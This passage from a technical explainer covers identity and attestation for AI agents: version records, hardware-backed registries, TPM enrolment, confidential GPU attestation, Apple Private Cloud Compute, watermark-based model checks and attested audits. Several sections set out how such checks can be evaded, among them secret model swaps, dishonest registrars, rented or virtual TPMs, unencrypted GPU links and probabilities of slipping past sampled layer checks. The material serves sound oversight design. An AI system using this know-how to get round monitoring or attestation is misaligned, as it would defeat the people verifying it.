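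Workload identity also doesn't replace the instance identifier. One booking program may serve hundreds of customers at once. Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an operator can process several instances together on the same hardware. A certificate for "hotel-booker" would cover Priya's agent and everybody else's, so the firm would still have to add the number 4471 itself. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that the certificate doesn't identify the model either. The container's hash would cover the weights if the firm packed them into the image, but many platforms download the model separately.

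### Keeping one name through many versions

The travel firm will eventually change the model, the system prompt or the tools. If it used the model's hash as the agent's name, Priya's agent would get a new name at every model update, and all the firm's agents on one version would have the same name. Ramil and colleagues require an identifier to give every agent a value that no other agent has. A *partial identifier* can have the same value for several agents. The model hash is a partial identifier, because all agents from one release share it.

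An invented extract from the firm's records shows how the two work together. The hashes are shortened, and the firm moves Priya's agent to a new model before it moves another customer's:

| Date | Agent | Version | Hash of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 4471 | 2.1 | c81e |
| 3 March | 4472 | 2.1 | c81e |
| 10 June | 4471 | 2.2 | 52d0 |
| 10 June | 4472 | 2.1 | c81e |

The firm needs both identifiers. If somebody finds a flaw in version 2.1, the firm can search for c81e to find every affected agent. If the hotel complains about a booking, the firm can search for 4471 to see which version that agent was running on the day it made the booking.

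The firm has to sign these records for outsiders to use them. At each change it would issue a record containing the persistent identifier, the new version number, the date, and hashes of the weights, prompt and settings. Ramil and colleagues propose most of these attributes, along with the issuer's identity and signature. The hotel looks up the latest record for 4471, verifies the signature, and checks whether it accepts version 2.2. If each record also contained the hash of the one before, the firm couldn't remove a version from the middle of the list without leaving a hash that didn't match. It could still show different lists to different hotels unless it published them in a transparency log.

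Designers disagree about which changes an agent's identity should survive. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of the identifier whenever the underlying model changes, so "booker-2.1:4471" couldn't keep its full name. *VET Your Agent* (2025) goes further and makes the ID the hash of a document that describes the agent's model and tools. Any edit to the document then produces a new ID, so edits can't go unnoticed, but the agent's history is lost unless someone links the old ID to the new one. *SoulAuth* (2026) instead keeps an agent's identity intact when its credentials are replaced. It also cites a design by Zhao and Zhao that treats even the model and the server as replaceable parts of a persisting agent.

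A persistent name with signed version records seems the better choice for the hotel, which needs the name for complaints and the hash for approvals. But a persistent name can mislead, because two years without an incident under version 2.1 is weak evidence about an agent that now runs a different model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that model developers announce material changes, such as fine-tuning, and that operators then have the agent vouched for again.

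### If the operator lies, or there is no operator

Suppose the travel firm moves its agents to a cheaper model on Tuesday and leaves the version record at 2.2. The record's signature is still valid, SPIRE still recognises the booking program, and Priya's delegation token is in order, so the hotel sees nothing wrong. Ramil and colleagues claim that a version mismatch would expose an agent that was secretly running an unapproved release, but that works only if somebody reports the real version. Their design leaves out trusted hardware and relies on changes in behaviour, such as slower responses, to reveal the swap.

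Operators can also mislead through carelessness. Chan and colleagues observe that as of April 2024, OpenAI had not updated GPT-4's system card, though it had released new versions of the model. Google's A2A protocol lets agents from different companies find and contact each other. Under the protocol, operators publish an "agent card" with each agent's name and skills, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no outsider confirms what operators write on these cards.

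An independent certifier could check the operator's claims, but certifiers can fail too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it claimed. The paper cites evidence from 2009 that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek it.

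The remaining safeguard is deterrence, as with signed model files. If a former employee or a court case reveals that the cheaper model was used, the hotel has signed proof of a false statement. That threat may not deter a newly formed company, so the hotel has to know which legal person it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues call checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent *identity binding*. The identity needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to someone with a valid claim, much as internet providers release customers' details to criminal investigators.

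Priya could also run an open model on her own laptop, without the travel firm. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't cover this case. If hotels required IDs, she would have to go back to an operator unless she could easily get an ID herself. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the website's domain name. An equivalent certificate for Priya's agent would give it a stable key, but no organisation would be accountable for the agent. Delegation tokens help somewhat, since she can still log in with her provider and sign for the agent. The hotel would then know that a person had authorised the booking, but it would have to trust her about which model she was running. A key in the laptop's hardware could tie the agent to that machine, but it wouldn't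 show that the owner was honest.

Employers have a similar problem with agents on staff laptops. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration tool that adds the employee, the agent program, its session and the laptop's serial number to the activity log of Amazon's cloud service. Together, these details are close to an instance identifier in practice. The tool recognises agents by labels they leave when they start other programs, which a malicious agent could remove. Steele calls the detection best-effort and intends it for everyday operations more than for security.

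Because so much is unsettled, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experimentation. They would start where agents can most affect the outside world, such as by moving large sums of money or contacting people. A bank might limit the number of requests from agents without IDs, but it should still serve them. Whether to make IDs compulsory is a separate dispute, in which privacy is a major concern. They see links between parent and child agents as a simple way for operators to find out whether naming individual instances is useful.

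## Identifiers tied to a physical device

A signed ID doesn't stop its owner from getting another one. If a hotel blocks a scammer's booking agent, he can register a new agent within minutes under a new name, with no record against it. He could also register ten thousand at once. Security engineers call it a *Sybil attack* when one party poses as many by creating many identities. Some designers therefore want an agent's identity to rest on a key that nobody can copy, held inside a chip that costs money to replace. A scammer would then have to buy another device to start again.

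*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) develops this idea in full. It is an individual Internet-Draft with no standing as a standard. Drake was aiming for the IETF's standards track in April 2026 but had relabelled the draft experimental by the third revision, dated 23 May. He runs 1id.com, a company that enrols agents under the scheme, and the two services he lists as accepting its credentials are also his. The fifth revision, dated 27 October 2026, changes several important parts of the May design.

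### Who keeps the register

Drake copies the division of labour behind internet domain names. At the top, a governance authority, like ICANN, sets policy and keeps a list of the chip manufacturers whose certificates it accepts. Below it, a registry operator maintains the central database, as Verisign does for .com. Competing registrars, like GoDaddy, check the agents' hardware, send the result to the registry and issue credentials.

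Drake's May version allowed for several registries, and any organisation with a domain name could run its own *namespace*, or set of identifiers. A device could back only one identity within each namespace, but it could enrol again in others. A scammer could therefore have enrolled one chip in fifty namespaces to get fifty identities, and the hotel would have noticed only by comparing hardware details across them. The October version closes this gap by allowing only one production namespace, called "global".

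The governance authority does not exist yet. In May, Drake barred everyone from issuing identities in the shared namespace until it did, but he now puts the namespace under an interim operator. So far, his reference registry can only create and check agent records, not process a change of device or registrar.

The registry gives each agent a random identifier of twenty consonants, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. Drake leaves out vowels and digits so that no identifier can spell a word or resemble a phone number. Otherwise people would enrol agents in bulk and keep the ones with attractive identifiers. An operator can also register a readable name, but the hotel should file complaints under the permanent identifier because the readable name may lapse.

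### How a TPM enrols

Each TPM contains a secret seed from which it derives an *endorsement key*, a key pair whose private half never leaves the chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half.

The endorsement key can decrypt messages but not sign them, so the TPM creates a second key, the *attestation key*, for signatures. The registrar has to establish that both keys are in the same chip. Otherwise a scammer could present a real chip's certificate together with a signing key that he had made in software and could copy freely. In the May version, enrolment has seven steps:

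1. The agent reads the endorsement key's certificate and has the TPM create an attestation key.
2. The agent sends the certificate and the public half of the attestation key to the registrar.
3. The registrar follows the certificate up to a manufacturer on the approved list. The issuer's name also shows whether the TPM is physical or virtual.
4. The registrar hashes the public half of the endorsement key. The result is the *hardware fingerprint*, and the registry checks that no other identity uses it.
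5. The registrar encrypts a secret so that only this endorsement key can decrypt it, and ties the secret to a hash of the attestation key's public description.
6. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both keys. The agent sends the secret back.
7. The registrar confirms that the secret is correct, registers the identity and issues a certificate that links the attestation key to the new identifier.

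The fingerprint comes from the key, not its certificate, so a chip keeps the same fingerprint when its certificate is reissued. But many TPMs have two certified endorsement keys, one for RSA and one for elliptic curves, and the May procedure accepted either. The two keys have different fingerprints, so one chip could have backed two identities.

In October Drake restricted enrolment to one standard RSA key per chip and replaced the challenge in steps 5 and 6. In the new challenge, the registrar encrypts a random value to the certified endorsement key. The registrar and the TPM both derive a session key from this value, which is never exposed to the agent's software. The registrar then sends the TPM two commands through the agent. The first makes the TPM derive its endorsement key again, and the result has to match the certificate. The second makes it create the attestation key from a fixed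 template. The TPM authenticates both replies with the session key, so the registrar can verify that they came from the certified chip. Drake has measured this procedure on only four TPMs, and his own registrar still uses an earlier procedure.

To enrol a USB security key or smart card, the registrar takes the serial number from the manufacturer's signed statement about the device and hashes it within a short text such as "piv:yubico:26877085". Someone who obtained that hash could recover an eight-digit serial number by trying all hundred million possibilities, which would take an ordinary computer about a minute. Drake requires the registry to encrypt the stored hashes and keep them out of public lookups.

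A chip can also get its secret from a *physical unclonable function* (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. For example, some memory cells tend to settle at 0 or 1 when powered on, depending on slight differences between their transistors. The resulting pattern is nearly the same each time a chip is powered on, and no other chip has the same pattern. Error correction turns the pattern into a stable key, which the chip doesn't have to store while it is switched off. A PUF makes a key harder to copy, but the registrar would still need the manufacturer's certificate to know that the key came from a chip.

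Once enrolled, the agent uses its chip key to sign a fresh challenge from its registrar and receives an access token. Drake suggests a token lifetime of about five minutes. The agent then signs its request to the hotel with the same key. The hotel looks up which registrar currently serves the agent, verifies that registrar's signature on the token, and checks that the request was signed with the key named in the token.

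### One identity per device

A physical device can only ever back one identity, but several devices can back the same identity, so an agent can move to a new server or keep a spare key in a safe. To add a device, the agent signs the request with one it has already enrolled. Adding a device doesn't give the agent a second reputation.

Under the scheme in *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026), a retired device stays in the record, which prevents people from escaping a bad reputation by enrolling the same hardware again. As a result, an innocent buyer of a used server can't use its TPM to enrol a new identity if that TPM has already backed one. An operator that loses its only enrolled device permanently loses control of its identity. Drake accepts this because a recovery service would let an attacker take over somebody else's identity by claiming to have lost a device.

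The identity is permanent. Drake compares it to a birth certificate, which nobody can revoke. The operator can declare that an agent has stopped operating, but the identifier and its history remain, and no registrar or authority can delete them or assign them to another agent. Only the link to a particular device can end. The May version let a registrar disable a device, while the October version requires a signature from one of the agent's active keys. If a manufacturer's certificates are compromised, the registry stops treating the affected devices as proof of physical hardware, but the agents keep their identities. The hotel can still refuse to deal with any agent.

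### What ten thousand identities cost

The economic argument fits in one line:

cost of N identities = N × price of the cheapest device the hotel accepts

Drake's companion draft on email estimates that the device costs about $20, plus $200 to $2,000 if the attacker also needs a host machine. It gives no source for these figures. At $20 each, ten thousand identities would cost $200,000, compared with practically nothing for the same number of software keys. Giving every device its own host would raise the total to roughly $2 million to $20 million, but a scammer can plug many USB keys into one computer, so $200,000 is the safer figure to plan with.

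A $20 device price can deter bulk abuse, where each identity earns little before someone blocks it, but not a single valuable fraud. Suppose a spammer makes a hundredth of a cent per message. He has to send 200,000 messages from each device to recover its price, and if a mail service blocks him after 1,000, he has earned only ten cents. A fraudster who hopes to get £40,000 out of a bank account won't be deterred by having to buy a $20 device.

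Virtual TPMs change the calculation. A hypervisor can create a TPM in software for each virtual machine, and its vendor's certificate for that TPM is valid. Whoever controls the hypervisor can create as many as they like. The price per identity is then close to zero, and so is the price of ten thousand. Drake sorts devices into five *trust tiers* to keep these cases apart. The costs in the last column apply his $20 estimate:

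| Trust tier | Where the key is | Identities from one device | Cost of 10,000 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Physical TPM, as a separate chip or in processor firmware | One | $200,000 or more |
| Portable | Smart card or USB security key | One | $200,000 or more |
| Enclave | Isolated part of a processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave | No fixed limit, since the owner can create new keys | About the price of one device |
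| Virtual | Virtual TPM or a key held by a cloud service | No fixed limit for whoever runs the infrastructure | Close to zero for that operator |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No limit | Close to zero |

These labels help only if the hotel acts on them. If it treats all five tiers alike, anyone can use a free software key, and the chips add no protection. Limiting each virtual identity separately doesn't help much, since ten thousand identities each making one booking request a day still make ten thousand requests a day. The hotel would have to limit the virtual tier as a whole, set a limit for each cloud operator, or accept only virtual identities with a good record. Drake recommends much stricter reputation thresholds for virtual TPMs and lets services reject them entirely where the stakes are high.

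The registry also has to prevent an identity from mixing strong and weak keys. Sovereign and portable devices can back the same identity, and so can enclave and virtual ones, but a physical TPM can't be combined with a virtual one. When an agent upgrades from a software key to a TPM, it has to retire the software key permanently. Otherwise, anyone who stole that key could still control an identity that appeared to be hardware-backed.

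### Cheaper ways around the price

The hotel normally sees the registrar's statement of the tier, not the manufacturer's certificate. A dishonest registrar could invent random fingerprints for ten thousand software keys and label the keys "sovereign". The central database would accept them all, because it can detect only duplicates. Drake concedes that the database doesn't limit the damage from a dishonest registrar, and relies on audits and on withdrawing the registrar's accreditation. In his email scheme, an agent can instead send the manufacturer's certificates with each message, so the recipient can check them without trusting a registrar. This also gives every recipient a permanent fingerprint of the device, which reduces privacy.

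An attacker can also use devices that belong to other people. Drake considers a network of 10,000 hacked computers and argues that it would yield only 10,000 identities, where software keys would yield millions. That limits the attacker, but the attacker hasn't paid $20 for any of them. If malware enrols a victim's TPM, the victim can't use that chip for a fresh identity even after removing the malware.

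Renting a device might be cheaper still. The owner of an idle desktop that will never need a reputation could sell an attacker signatures from its TPM. The scheme's only defence against a willing owner is to block the device after it has been misused.

Drake estimates that physically extracting a key from a chip costs $50,000 to $200,000. The attacker could then impersonate only that one device. Buying another device is a far cheaper way to get an additional identity.

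Honest operators also have to pay for a device per identity, so the travel firm would need 10,000 devices to give a sovereign or portable identity to each of 10,000 customers' agents. An agent in a rented virtual machine normally has access only to a virtual TPM, so unless the firm attaches physical keys somewhere, its agents go into a weaker tier however well they behave. Drake avoids part of this cost by giving an identity to each independently accountable actor, not to every running copy of a program. The firm could enrol its booking service once, but it would then have to assign identifiers to its customers' agents itself, as it does with SPIFFE.

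### A device is not an agent

The email draft shows the difference between a device and the agent using it. In March 2026 Drake claimed that recipients could verify that an email "was composed on a device" with genuine security hardware. By the end of April Drake had changed this, and the draft now claims to prove "hardware presence, not message composition locale". The correction was necessary because a model in a data centre can write a message and send it to a laptop in another country, where a security key signs it. The recipient learns that somebody with access to the security key approved the message, but not where the text came from or what wrote it.

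One machine can also run many agents. If they all attest with the same TPM, they share a fingerprint. Drake wants them to share a reputation too, so that whoever runs the machine has a reason to police them. This may work for a company that controls all the agents on its server, but when unrelated customers share a machine, one customer's spam can get the others' messages blocked.

An agent can also change machines, so Drake lets one identity have several devices. But an operator could use the same procedure to sell an agent's reputation, by adding the buyer's device to the identity and then disabling his own. He could also just hand over the USB key, since whoever holds a device can sign with it. The registry can record when control last changed in the first case, but it would have no record of the second. Tying identity to hardware makes it difficult to discard a bad record without paying,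 but it doesn't prevent these sales.

The registry stores each identifier, its devices and their history, but not records of an agent's conduct. Drake leaves those to the services that deal with agents and to independent reputation companies, so that the identity provider doesn't become a surveillance system. He also warns that the tier is only a starting signal, because an unknown agent with a physical TPM may deserve less trust than one with a software key and years of good conduct.

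Most of the deterrent effect of a permanent hardware identifier comes from the shared record of complaints it makes possible. If a hotel blocks an agent for fake bookings, an airline won't find out from the registry. Someone has to collect complaints, judge whether they are true and publish them under the agent's identifier. Without such a service, a scammer needs a new device only to return to the same hotel and can use the old one everywhere else.

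Finally, the software that uses the key can change. Drake's October template for the attestation key requires an empty authorisation policy, so an operator can't tie the key to approved boot measurements as BitLocker does. Any program with sufficient access to the TPM can use the key, including malware on the agent's machine. Drake states that his identities imply nothing about the model, its behaviour or its safety, and leaves measured boot to a separate layer. Like a signed ID, a chip key wouldn't reveal the travel firm's secret switch to a cheaper model.

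## Attesting the model that is running

Advocates of attesting running systems argue that only the machine running the model can expose a secret switch to a cheaper one, because only that machine has the weights in memory when the model writes a payment request to a bank. They want the machine to sign a report that identifies the weights and settings and that the bank can tie to the request.

### Why a GPU needs a confidential VM beside it

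A confidential VM alone does not protect the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a large model's computation. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continued it in the newer Blackwell generation. NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what they could of the rest from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

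A GPU gets its programs, weights and inputs from a driver on the main processor, and NVIDIA puts this driver inside the confidential VM. If the driver ran in ordinary memory, the cloud provider's hypervisor could copy the weights on their way to the GPU or substitute a different model. Neither would change the GPU's report, which covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not what the driver sends. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the confidential VM has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

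The connection between the two chips lies outside both protected areas, and the GPU can't read the VM's encrypted memory directly. The VM therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a *staging buffer*, ordinary memory that both chips can reach. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. Results come back the same way. A counter on each channel advances with every message, so the host can't resend an old one.

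### How the GPU proves its state

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret *device identity key* into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, a small security processor runs first, using code fixed in the chip. It verifies NVIDIA's signature on the next internal processor's firmware before starting that processor, so the GPU should refuse altered firmware, like a PC with Secure Boot.

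The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the *attestation key*, which signs its reports. Different firmware would produce a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and three more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root.

During start-up, the GPU and the driver in the VM also open an encrypted session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol. They agree on one master secret and, on an H100, derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for commands, bulk data and error messages. A firewall on the GPU stops the host from reading the protected memory and most of the control registers.

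A checking program inside the VM requests the GPU's certificates and traces them to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. Next it requests the signed report, which has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version. If every measurement matches, the user can switch the GPU to a state where it accepts work. NVIDIA makes the chip, writes the firmware, supplies the reference values and runs the revocation service.

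Outsiders can't read most of that firmware. They also can't read the part of NVIDIA's software that prepares programs and data for the GPU, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects model weights in transit. The researchers couldn't determine which internal processor signs the reports, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different ones. With protection switched on, they scanned the GPU's whole register space in about 4.2 million reads. Of those reads, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. Most of these registers have no public documentation.

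Gu and colleagues also found leaks in their experiments. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the details of the queue, so a hostile host could see when commands pass and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. Even if nobody has forged the GPU report, a match therefore shows the bank only that the chip is running NVIDIA's release, and the bank has to trust NVIDIA for the quality of that release.

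### From encrypted weights to a signed answer

Suppose a developer lets the operator run its model in a rented data centre but supplies the weights only in encrypted form. The approved VM image contains the software that runs the model and a small program, called the *loader* here, that fetches and measures the weights. Steps 1 to 5 take place at start-up, and steps 6 and 7 when the agent connects to the bank:

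1. The host starts the confidential VM, and the CPU measures its initial contents. These include the loader but not the weights.
2. The loader creates a key pair and contacts the developer's key server, which sends back a random challenge.
3. The loader obtains a CPU report that contains a hash of the challenge and its public key. It also obtains a GPU report for the same challenge, and sends both.
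4. The key server verifies the signatures and compares the measurements with the developer's reference values for the VM and NVIDIA's for the GPU. If they match, it encrypts the key for the weights so that only the loader can open it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights, hashes them as they pass, and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted session. It also hashes the rest of the configuration.
6. The agent connects to the bank, which sends a fresh challenge. The loader creates a new session key for this connection and obtains a second CPU report.
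7. The bank's verifier checks that report. The bank accepts the payment request only if it arrives over the channel that the session key protects.

Key release gives the developer some control over the operator. If the operator edits the loader, the CPU measurement changes, the key server withholds the key, and the weights stay encrypted. An open model has no key to withhold, because anyone can download the weights, but the last two steps work just as well.

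The second CPU report connects the model to the payment request. Intel's and AMD's reports both have a 64-byte field that software inside the VM can fill, and the hardware signs this field together with the launch measurement. The loader fills it with

report data = H(challenge || session key || weight hash || configuration hash)

where the session key is the public half of the key pair from step 6. The private half never leaves the VM. The bank chose the challenge, sees the session key on its own connection and has the two approved hashes on file, so it can compute the same value and compare.

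The two-digit hash from the boot example (the remainder after division by 97) can show what each item contributes. The bank's challenge is 27, the session key on its connection is 64, and the approved hashes are 76 for the weights and 15 for the configuration. The bank joins these four values, hashes the result, and expects 93.

| What the operator sends | Values in the report | Report data |
|---|---|---|
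| A report from the approved system | 27, 64, 76, 15 | **93** |
| An old report, made for an earlier challenge | 26, 64, 76, 15 | **66** |
| A report made for another machine's connection | 27, 65, 76, 15 | **05** |
| A report from a cheaper model | 27, 64, 77, 15 | **96** |
| A report made with an edited system prompt | 27, 64, 76, 16 | **94** |

The third row matters because an operator could use one machine running the claimed model to produce reports and another to answer customers. The report contains the first machine's session key, so the bank would notice that its own connection uses a different key.

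### Who measures the weights

The CPU signs the report data without checking whether it is true. A dishonest program could load a cheaper model, write the approved model's hash into the formula and get a valid signature. The launch measurement protects the bank against this by identifying the program that wrote the report data, but someone must also have read that program and confirmed that it hashes the weights it loads.

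Without the loader, neither the CPU report nor the GPU report would contain anything about the weights. Sokolov noted this omission in some deployments. A bank that sees "attested on confidential GPUs" in a contract should ask which program hashes the weights and where the hash appears in the report.

The approved image must also keep the operator out. The hardware stops the host from changing a running VM, but the operator rents the VM and could ordinarily log in as its administrator. If the image allowed this, the operator could replace the model after the loader had hashed it. The formula doesn't cover the GPU, so the bank relies on the loader to have checked the GPU's report before sending the GPU any weights. A stricter version could add a hash of the GPU report as a fifth item so that the bank could check the report itself.

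One report can cover a whole connection, since every later message travels under the same session key, until the bank sends a new challenge.

### Hopper and Blackwell

Many models are too big for one GPU and are split across several, which exchange intermediate results over fast links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. The first software for confidential H100s allowed only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA later added a mode that covers eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them, and the attestation measures the switches as well as the GPUs. This mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. An attacker who could tap those links inside the server might read or alter the traffic, and the attestation reports would still match the expected values.

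Blackwell GPUs can encrypt these links and may also encrypt data in the GPU's own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) state in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory and that Blackwell's B100 does, although they had no B100 to test. On an H100, the firewall keeps other software out of the protected memory, and the chip's packaging is the main obstacle to physical probing. Gu and colleagues exclude such probing from their analysis because it is difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

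NVIDIA states on its marketing page *Confidential AI Solutions* that its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a full rack of 72 GPUs. Chip makers are also working on ways for a GPU to read a confidential VM's memory directly, which would remove the staging buffer and much of the associated software encryption.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they also publish unfavorable results. Chrapek and colleagues tested a rented H100, and Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested an H100 and its successor, the H200. SGLang and vLLM are programs for running language models.

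| Study | Hardware | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5%, over ten input and output lengths |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, SGLang as shipped | 34–39% |
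| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD host | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4–8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | 9% |

The protection hardly slows GPU arithmetic. Most of the delay comes from communication, including the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that launching one operation on the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, vLLM launched about 185 operations for each step in which the model produced new text. At roughly 12 extra microseconds each, these should add 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 for the whole step without protection. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of operations and launching them together.

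The 34–39% loss has a related cause. SGLang normally copies each finished piece of text back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next, but with the protection on, the GPU has to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the loss by moving the copying to a separate thread. The standard releases of these programs don't yet include this change, so an operator who switches the protection on without it could lose a third of the machine's capacity.

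Encrypting the links between GPUs also slows a model that runs on several of them. On B200s, encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers between GPUs by 11–18%, and small transfers took about four times as long. The GPUs exchange most of this data while they read the input, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. On eight GPUs with an input of about 1,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), the performance loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Each figure comes from a single run, and another run with the longer answers gave 4.8%, so only the overall trend is reliable. A payment agent that reads a customer's instructions and returns a short request would be at the high end of this range, unless the model writes out long reasoning first.

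NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead on Blackwell, and the independent figures broadly agree for a well-tuned service. None of the three studies timed the attestation itself. Asad and Grunseid also left out confidential VM startup time, which matters to operators that start and stop machines as demand changes.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a service built on attestation, Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a user's phone or laptop. In its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to use personal data only to answer the request, to delete it afterwards, and to keep it even from Apple staff during processing. The system also has to prevent privileged access to running servers, which is another form of the operator login problem.

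Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, was most impressed by how Apple lets others check its promises. Apple publishes the software image of every production build, and users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running a published image. Researchers can examine the images with tools that Apple released alongside *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, and Apple pays for reports of flaws. The user's device is the relying party and checks each server's proof automatically, so the user doesn't have to inspect hashes.

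Private Cloud Compute began on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google Cloud that uses NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. The bank's operator might rent similar hardware, and the extension is good evidence that combined CPU and GPU attestation can work in a large commercial service.

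Apple's purpose is different from the bank's, though. Its five core requirements are stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability (an attacker should not be able to single out one user) and verifiable transparency. They protect the user's data but do not ensure that a particular approved model will answer. For that, the bank would need an additional reference value for the weights, from someone who had evaluated the model.

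### Models on users' own devices

Phones rarely have a confidential GPU, and the protected part of a phone's processor has little memory. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 10 to 32 megabytes for Arm's TrustZone, the usual design, while even a compact language model needs hundreds of megabytes or more. The paper's system is meant to let device makers stop resellers from replacing the installed model. It enlarges the protected area with a small virtual machine, but runs the model outside that area and checks only a few of the model's layers at a time.

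The check uses watermarks instead of hashes. Before release, the maker adjusts each layer slightly so that, for certain secret inputs, its output encodes a known string of bits. While the model is running, the protected program picks layers at random, copies them in, feeds them the secret inputs and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device blocks the model. By default, the check runs once every 100 tokens.

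Suppose someone has altered 4 of a model's 36 layers and each check samples 4. The chance that one check misses all the altered layers is

(32/36) × (31/35) × (30/34) × (29/33) ≈ 0.61

An answer of 1,000 tokens involves ten checks, and the chance of evading them all is 0.61<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.007. If the attacker changes only one layer, each check misses it with probability 32/36, and the chance of evading all ten rises to about 31%. Both figures assume that an altered layer always fails its check. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for layers they had fine-tuned, but a watermark could survive a smaller edit that a hash would catch.

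The checks added 8–9% to the time per token on average, whereas running the whole model inside the protected area added several hundred per cent. The design relies on the phone's operating system to report changes to the model's memory, so it defends poorly against an owner who has modified that system. The device uses the result of the checks only to allow or block the model. A bank that received a payment request from the phone would need the protected program to sign the result together with the bank's challenge, but the design does not include this step.

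## Attaching audits, guardrails and action records to an attestation

A matching hash shows a bank that an agent is running the approved weights and settings, but not how the agent behaves. Some advocates of attestation therefore want to attach evidence of behavior. An auditor could test the model inside a TEE and publish a signed score. The operator could prove that a guardrail screened a particular answer, or have the agent's machine sign a record of what the agent did.

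These proposals reuse the field in the CPU's attestation report that the loader fills with hashes of the weights and configuration. A testing program could put the hash of a score there instead. As with the loader, somebody would need to read the testing program's code, because the CPU would sign a false score too.

### Auditing a model inside a TEE

A developer may not want to hand its weights to an auditor. The auditor may not want to hand over the test questions either, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both send their secrets to a TEE that neither can look into. The auditor first agrees on the test program and the questions with a regulator. The scheme then has three steps:

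1. *Prepare.* The developer sends its model to a TEE, which makes a smaller, quantized version and signs a statement containing the hashes of both. A developer whose model already fits in the TEE can skip this step.
2. *Audit.* The developer sends the model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither the test program nor the model can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes the overall score and a signed statement about the audit.
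3. *Inference.* Another TEE downloads the earlier statements, loads the model and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. When a user sends a prompt, the TEE returns the answer with a signed statement that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The developer or auditor checks the TEE's attestation before sending a file. The developer's key server does the same before it releases the key for encrypted weights. The signed statements go into a transparency log.

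An ordinary audit gives the bank a report about a named model, but the bank has only the operator's word that the same model wrote the payment request. With the statement from the third step, the bank could look up the audit in the log and confirm that the hashes match. This check would also catch honest mistakes, such as an operator deploying the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues describe an audit statement that covers the score, but in their published pseudocode the TEE signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the score separately. Anyone who carried the signature and the score to the log could change the score without invalidating the signature. An implementer would have to add the score to the signed data.

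The score may also fail to describe the agent the bank deals with. The scheme lets a developer audit the quantized model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the quantized model approximates the full one. The two can behave differently, so the score is only indirect evidence about the deployed model. The auditor also uses its own prompts, while the agent has a system prompt and tools from its operator. To cover that agent, the auditor would have to test the whole configuration and retest it whenever the operator changed it.

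### What the audit prototype cost

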